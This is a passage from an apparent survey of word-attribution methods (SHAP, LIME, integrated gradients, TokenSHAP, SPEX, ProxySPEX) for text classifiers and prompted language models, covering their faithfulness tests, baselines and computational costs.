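| SHAP | 0.473 | 9.47 | 0.528 | 4.93 |
| LIME | 0.440 | 9.65 | 0.616 | 4.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.441 | 9.85 | 0.650 | 4.78 |

SHAP did best for the LSTM and integrated gradients for the convolutional network. Siwek and colleagues don't state how many articles they explained, but their reported averages are consistent with 60 articles or a multiple of 60. With only 60, the differences in the number of words could easily be chance. Zafar and colleagues explained 1,000 texts per dataset, and Mariotti and colleagues explained at least 1,202 mosaics.

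The setup also favors integrated gradients, because [PAD] is both their baseline and the token that the test uses to remove words. SHAP had only 100 masked versions of each article, although articles could be up to 750 tokens long. Yang and colleagues got mostly noise on reviews with twice as many, so SHAP's poor result for the convolutional network may come from having too few masked versions.

Another problem with the measure is that Siwek and colleagues define the classifier's output as the probability of one fixed class, whichever class it predicts. Removing important words from an article in the other class should raise that probability, so drops and rises can cancel in the average. This might explain why their separate measure of comprehensiveness was only 0.014 for integrated gradients on the LSTM, while the average drop was 0.441.

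Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, prefers integrated gradients to SHAP and to attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. Despite its title, the paper tests a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. It reports no scores or sample size, and it judges faithfulness by whether the highlighted words "plausibly influence" the prediction, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. It also found that SHAP's scores varied from run to run, in agreement with the larger experiments on KernelSHAP.

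## Do the methods work when the classifier is a prompted language model?

A general language model can classify text without being trained for the task. The user writes a prompt containing an instruction, such as "Answer with one word, positive or negative", and the text to be judged. We can still apply all three attribution methods, but we have to reconsider which output to explain, which parts of the prompt to treat as players, and what to substitute for a missing word.

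A BERT classifier has one output per class, whereas a language model has one per token in its vocabulary. To explain its answer, we have to choose the label words and look up the probability of each as the next token. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, does this for prompts that ask for the letter A or B, using the score

f(x) = log [p(A) / p(B)]

This score ignores all other replies. If a damaged prompt gives A a probability of 0.006 and B 0.003, the score is the same as for 0.6 and 0.3, although in the first case the model would almost certainly write something else.

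The label also has to be the first thing the model writes. Many current models write out their reasoning first, so the label depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt. To avoid this, Mohammadi turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level.

Most language models have not learned to treat [MASK] as a blank, though there are exceptions such as the diffusion model in the last section. Removing words from the instruction can also change the task. For instance, removing "or negative" from the example above leaves an instruction to answer with one word, "positive".

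Models available only through an interface expose no gradients, which rules out integrated gradients but leaves erasure and Shapley values. Some interfaces also hide the probabilities or list them only for the most likely tokens, so users must estimate the missing probabilities from repeated replies. If 70 of 100 replies are "positive", the estimate of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.046. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.065, so 100 calls with a word and 100 without it are too few to detect that removing it lowers the probability by 0.05.

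Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, also argue that comparing two single replies is not enough, because they may differ by chance. Their method swaps each token for its nearest neighbors in an embedding space, collects many replies to both versions of the prompt and tests whether the replies have changed. This avoids a placeholder, but it measures the effect of substituting a similar word, so a classifier that relies heavily on "superb" might give the same replies when "excellent" replaces it.

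### Integrated gradients on language models

People who run a model themselves can still compute its gradients. *Jacobian Scopes* reports that integrated gradients from a zero baseline give too much weight to the first tokens of a prompt, but it shows this for only one sentence. In that example, Llama 3.2 predicts the word "liberal" in a text that mentions Columbia. The norm of the plain gradient highlights "Columbia", while integrated gradients give more weight to tokens near the beginning.

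The paper traces this to the part of the path near the baseline, where the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few positions. It attributes this pattern to attention sinks, the tendency of these models to attend heavily to the first tokens, whatever they are. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

The paper's larger experiment had more mixed results. It covered six models with one to four billion parameters and two tasks: predicting the last word of a story passage (LAMBADA) and predicting the last word of an English translation from German. The experiment replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct word, averaged over 1,000 passages, with a larger drop indicating a better explanation.

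| Model | LAMBADA: integrated gradients | LAMBADA: gradient norm | Translation: integrated gradients | Translation: gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 1.64 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.50 | 1.78 | 1.34 | 1.06 |

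Integrated gradients beat the gradient norm in five of the twelve cases, including all four with Qwen. For Gemma 3 4B on translation, they also beat every other method in the paper. But they did much worse with Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, even though the test removed words using the integrated gradients baseline.

Some of these differences depend on the stand-in. When the test used padding tokens instead, the two methods were almost equal on both Gemma models, and integrated gradients were no longer ahead on translation. Integrated gradients were still behind on Llama and slightly ahead on Qwen.

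The experiment used only 20 steps, while other researchers needed about 500 for models with seven or eight billion parameters. It also used only a zero baseline, and neither task required the model to produce a label. The results are a good reason to try the plain gradient first, since it takes one backward pass, but they don't show that integrated gradients fail on language models in general.

### Scoring a prompt by its replies

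*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) does not use probabilities. It treats the prompt's tokens, or longer pieces of the prompt, as the players and deletes the absent ones. A coalition's value is the similarity between the model's reply to the shortened prompt and its reply to the full one, based on the words the two replies share, with rarer words counting more.

Measuring the similarity between replies suits long replies better than labels. If both replies are a single word, the similarity is 1 when the label stays the same and 0 when it changes. A deletion that cuts the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.55 would then usually not change the value.

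The method always runs the n prompts that lack exactly one token, plus a random sample of other combinations. A token's score is the average similarity over the prompts that contain it, minus the average over those that don't. Despite the name, these scores are not Shapley values, which weight combinations by size. For example, suppose the value is 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is 1/3, but the difference between the averages is only 1/4 even with every combination included, because one in four of the combinations containing a given word has all three.

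If the method uses only the n one-token deletions, it ranks tokens exactly as leave-one-out does. The published algorithm limits the total to n prompts, and the deletions use all of them, so as printed it never draws the random sample. This is probably a misprint, because the experiments vary the sample size. The extra prompts improved accuracy only once the sample reached about 40% of all combinations, which would be about 419,000 calls for a 20-token prompt.

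To test the scores, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the inserted words scored lower than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033, compared with 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to rate the words and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so 0.017 gives some idea of the noise. They did not include leave-one-out in the comparison, which would show whether the random combinations add anything.

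### Asking a model to score every combination at once

*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) uses larger players on financial text. In its short examples, the players are phrases and the stand-ins are neutral phrases chosen by hand, such as "financial statement" for "earnings". This keeps every text readable, but someone has to decide what counts as neutral for each phrase.

In one example, BART-large-MNLI classifies the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" by industry. The model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it handles new labels by turning them into sentences. With both "AI" and "lending" deleted, the model gives the technology sector a probability of 0.24. Restoring only "AI" raises this to 0.82, restoring only "lending" lowers it to 0.05, and restoring both gives 0.56. The Shapley values are about 0.55 for "AI" and −0.22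 for "lending". These values make sense, and computing them for two words takes only four runs of the model.

Chen and Guo also prove that Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy several axioms suggested by financial reasoning. Under one axiom, a phrase must not get a negative score if it never lowers the output in any context. Another adapts demand monotonicity to text, with a stronger phrase in place of a larger number. These axioms are sensible, but leave-one-out satisfies them too, so they are no reason to prefer Shapley values. They also don't cover a word such as "bad", whose effect changes sign with context.

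In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 rates the risk described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10. Each section under a risk heading is a player, so a report with six headings has 64 coalitions. For Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, the Shapley values, averaged over 30 runs, divide the total of 10 into 4.04 for credit risks, 2.75 for market and liquidity risks, about 1 for each of three other sections, and 0.22 for general risks.

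Each run gave GPT-5.2 a single prompt that contained the full text, listed the 64 combinations of headings and asked for 64 scores. The model never received a report with a section removed, and its scores for these hypothetical reports may differ from those it would give the real ones. The prompt required a score of 0 for the empty combination and for generic statements, so the low score for general risks partly follows from the instructions.

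Chen and Guo consider the results consistent with the bank's collapse in March 2023. But GPT-5.2 was released more than two years later, and its training data almost certainly included reports of the collapse. Wells Fargo, which did not collapse, also received a total of 10.

The analysis of the shoe company Crocs replaced omitted sections with the previous year's versions and made a separate call to the model for each combination. With 64 combinations and 30 runs, this took 1,920 calls. The increase in risk was 5.33, of which financial and accounting risks accounted for 2.80. The section on the economy scored −0.70, which fits the easing of the pandemic. This is a proper erasure experiment, and last year's text is a natural baseline for measuring what changed.

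They also ran two checks. In the first, the ranking of sections was stable between runs when the scores were far apart, but sections with nearly equal scores often changed places. In the second, removing the highest-scored sections changed the risk score more than removing the lowest-scored ones. For the two banks, the second check is only as reliable as the model's estimates for reports it was never given.

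### Why the instructions can outscore the text

Mohammadi studies a different use of language models, as stand-ins for customers in market research. One prompt offers flight A for $200 and five hours, and flight B for $350 and two hours, and ends with "Answer with a single letter, A or B." The players are the prompt's 49 pieces: words, line breaks, punctuation after a value, and each price or travel time with its unit. To remove a piece, Mohammadi replaces a word with an underscore but deletes a line break or separate punctuation mark. Mohammadi ran this on four open models with 1,000 random orders, which takes up to 50,000 calls per question.

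For Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of the credit, counting positive and negative scores alike. The "B." at the end of the instruction had the largest score. Over 16 versions of the question, the median share of credit given to the prices and times ranged across models from 8.6% for Muse Glimmer to 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B.

It would be easy to conclude that the models mostly ignore the flights, but other results in the paper contradict this. Whenever one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, all four models chose it with a probability above 0.9. Removing a price or travel time from the full prompt also had a large effect on Muse Glimmer. The table gives its scores in log-odds, with positive numbers favoring flight A:

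| Piece of the prompt | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| "$200" (flight A) | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (flight A) | −0.20 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (flight B) | −0.03 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (flight B) | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| "or" (in the instruction) | −0.72 | −3.06 |
| "B." (in the instruction) | −1.30 | −2.00 |

Leave-one-out gives all four flight details the expected sign. Their Shapley values are small because, on average, half of the other pieces are replaced with underscores, and "$350" means little without the words that identify its flight. The instruction has a high Shapley value partly because, without it, the model isn't told to choose between two letters. Shapley values give credit to the words that establish the task as well as those that decide the answer.

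The flight details' share also depends on the number of players. If all 49 pieces mattered equally, the four details would get 8.2%, slightly less than the 11.2% they got. For Qwen 3.8 27B, grouping the words changed the median share much more than changing the stand-in did. With every word as a player, the median was 19.1%, and it stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% when the stand-in was an empty string or random tokens, or when the method explained a probability instead of the log-odds. It rose to 40.8% when Mohammadi grouped the words into ten phrases, and to 64.7% when everything except the four details was one player.

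For a classifier, it usually makes sense to keep the instruction in every coalition and use only parts of the judged text as players. The scores then explain how the text changed the answer, given the task. To test whether the wording of the instruction matters, we can compare complete prompts. Mohammadi does this in a second experiment, where the players are ten small edits and a $150 change in price. Every combination is a readable question, and 2,048 calls give exact Shapley values. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together got more credit than the price change on half of the 16 questions.

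A sentence can also have a large effect but get a low score. Adding "You are a consumer" before the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562. The added sentence received only about 1% of the credit, because it mainly changed how the model responded to the other words. Running the prompt with and without the sentence takes two calls and shows its effect more clearly.

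### Searching for the few combinations that matter

Single-word scores cannot represent such effects, and listing every combination of words quickly becomes impractical. A 100-word text has about 79 million groups of up to five words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few of these groups matter and searches for them directly.

The method writes the value function as a sum of terms, one for each group of words. For "not bad", let a be 1 if "not" is present and −1 if it is hidden, and define b in the same way for "bad". The four scores from earlier (0, −0.2, −0.8 and 0.6) then give

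v = −0.1 + 0.3a + 0b + 0.4ab

The largest term in the formula is the one for the pair, but the Shapley values of 0.6 and 0 don't show this. They are twice the coefficients of a and b. In longer texts, a term for three words also contributes, and twice its coefficient is split equally among those words. Terms for two or four words cancel out.

A text of n words has 2ⁿ such terms. SPEX hides words in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, which are normally used to recover damaged data. Each pattern adds many terms together. If only one term in a sum is large, SPEX can work out which words that term contains from how the term's sign changes between patterns. With the published settings, SPEX calls the model about 3,840 × log₂ n times, or about 38,000 times for 1,000 words.

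Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, add the assumption that important groups contain smaller important groups. If "never", "fails" and "impress" matter together, then some pairs of them probably matter too. The method has four steps:

1. Hide random sets of words and record the model's output for each.
2. Train a set of decision trees to predict the output from which words are present.
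3. Extract the terms from the trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests.
4. Re-estimate their coefficients by regression if this improves the predictions.

On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many calls as SPEX for the same accuracy, but total time fell only about threefold on the reviews and fivefold on the captions. Over four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted outputs for new masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a regression that gives each word one score and sets many scores to zero. LASSO stopped improving with more calls, as expected if its remaining error comes from interactions between words.

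The evidence that important groups contain smaller important ones comes from 20 examples each of the review and caption tasks. More than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one word from an important group were also important. But the models were DistilBERT and CLIP, which are not prompted language models. ProxySPEX also beat LASSO on question answering with eight-billion-parameter Llama models, which indirectly supports the assumption for those models.

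The accuracy figures were measured on heavily damaged inputs. A random mask on a 1,000-word text almost always hides between 450 and 550 words, so a formula can predict these outputs well and still be wrong about the complete text. The hidden words were replaced with [MASK], which the Llama models never learned to treat as a blank. Butler and colleagues also removed the words each method ranked as most influential, and removing ProxySPEX's words changed the output more than removing LASSO's. This test is better evidence about the full text, although it also replaces words with [MASK].

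### Calls for a 1,000-token prompt

Suppose a prompt contains 1,000 tokens in 50 sentences. The table shows how many texts the model has to read when the players are tokens and when they are sentences:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 | 51 |
| KernelSHAP, library default | 4,048 | 2,148 |
| Sampling 25 orders | 24,977 | 1,227 |
| ProxySPEX, range of budgets tested | 19,900–79,700 | 560–2,260 |
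| SPEX, published settings | 38,300 | 21,700 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

At one second per call, sampling 25 orders takes about seven hours for tokens and 20 minutes for sentences, unless the calls run in parallel. If one placeholder replaces each missing token, the token version sends about 25 million tokens to the model. At $1 per million tokens, one explanation would cost $25 for tokens and about $1.20 for sentences. If the interface doesn't return probabilities and estimating them takes 100 replies per text, the number of calls is 100 times higher.

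Scoring whole sentences avoids most of this computation, but opposing words in the same sentence can cancel out. "The acting is superb but the plot is dull" may score close to zero, and a reader would think the classifier had ignored it. A method such as ProxySPEX can still detect interactions between sentences, but not between words in the same sentence.

A compromise is to score the sentences first and then the words in the most important ones, keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged. Kang and colleagues mention earlier methods that similarly work down from paragraphs to words. With 25 orders at each stage and three 20-token sentences in the second, this takes about 2,700 calls instead of 25,000. It would still miss "superb" and "dull" in the example above, because their sentence would not reach the second stage.
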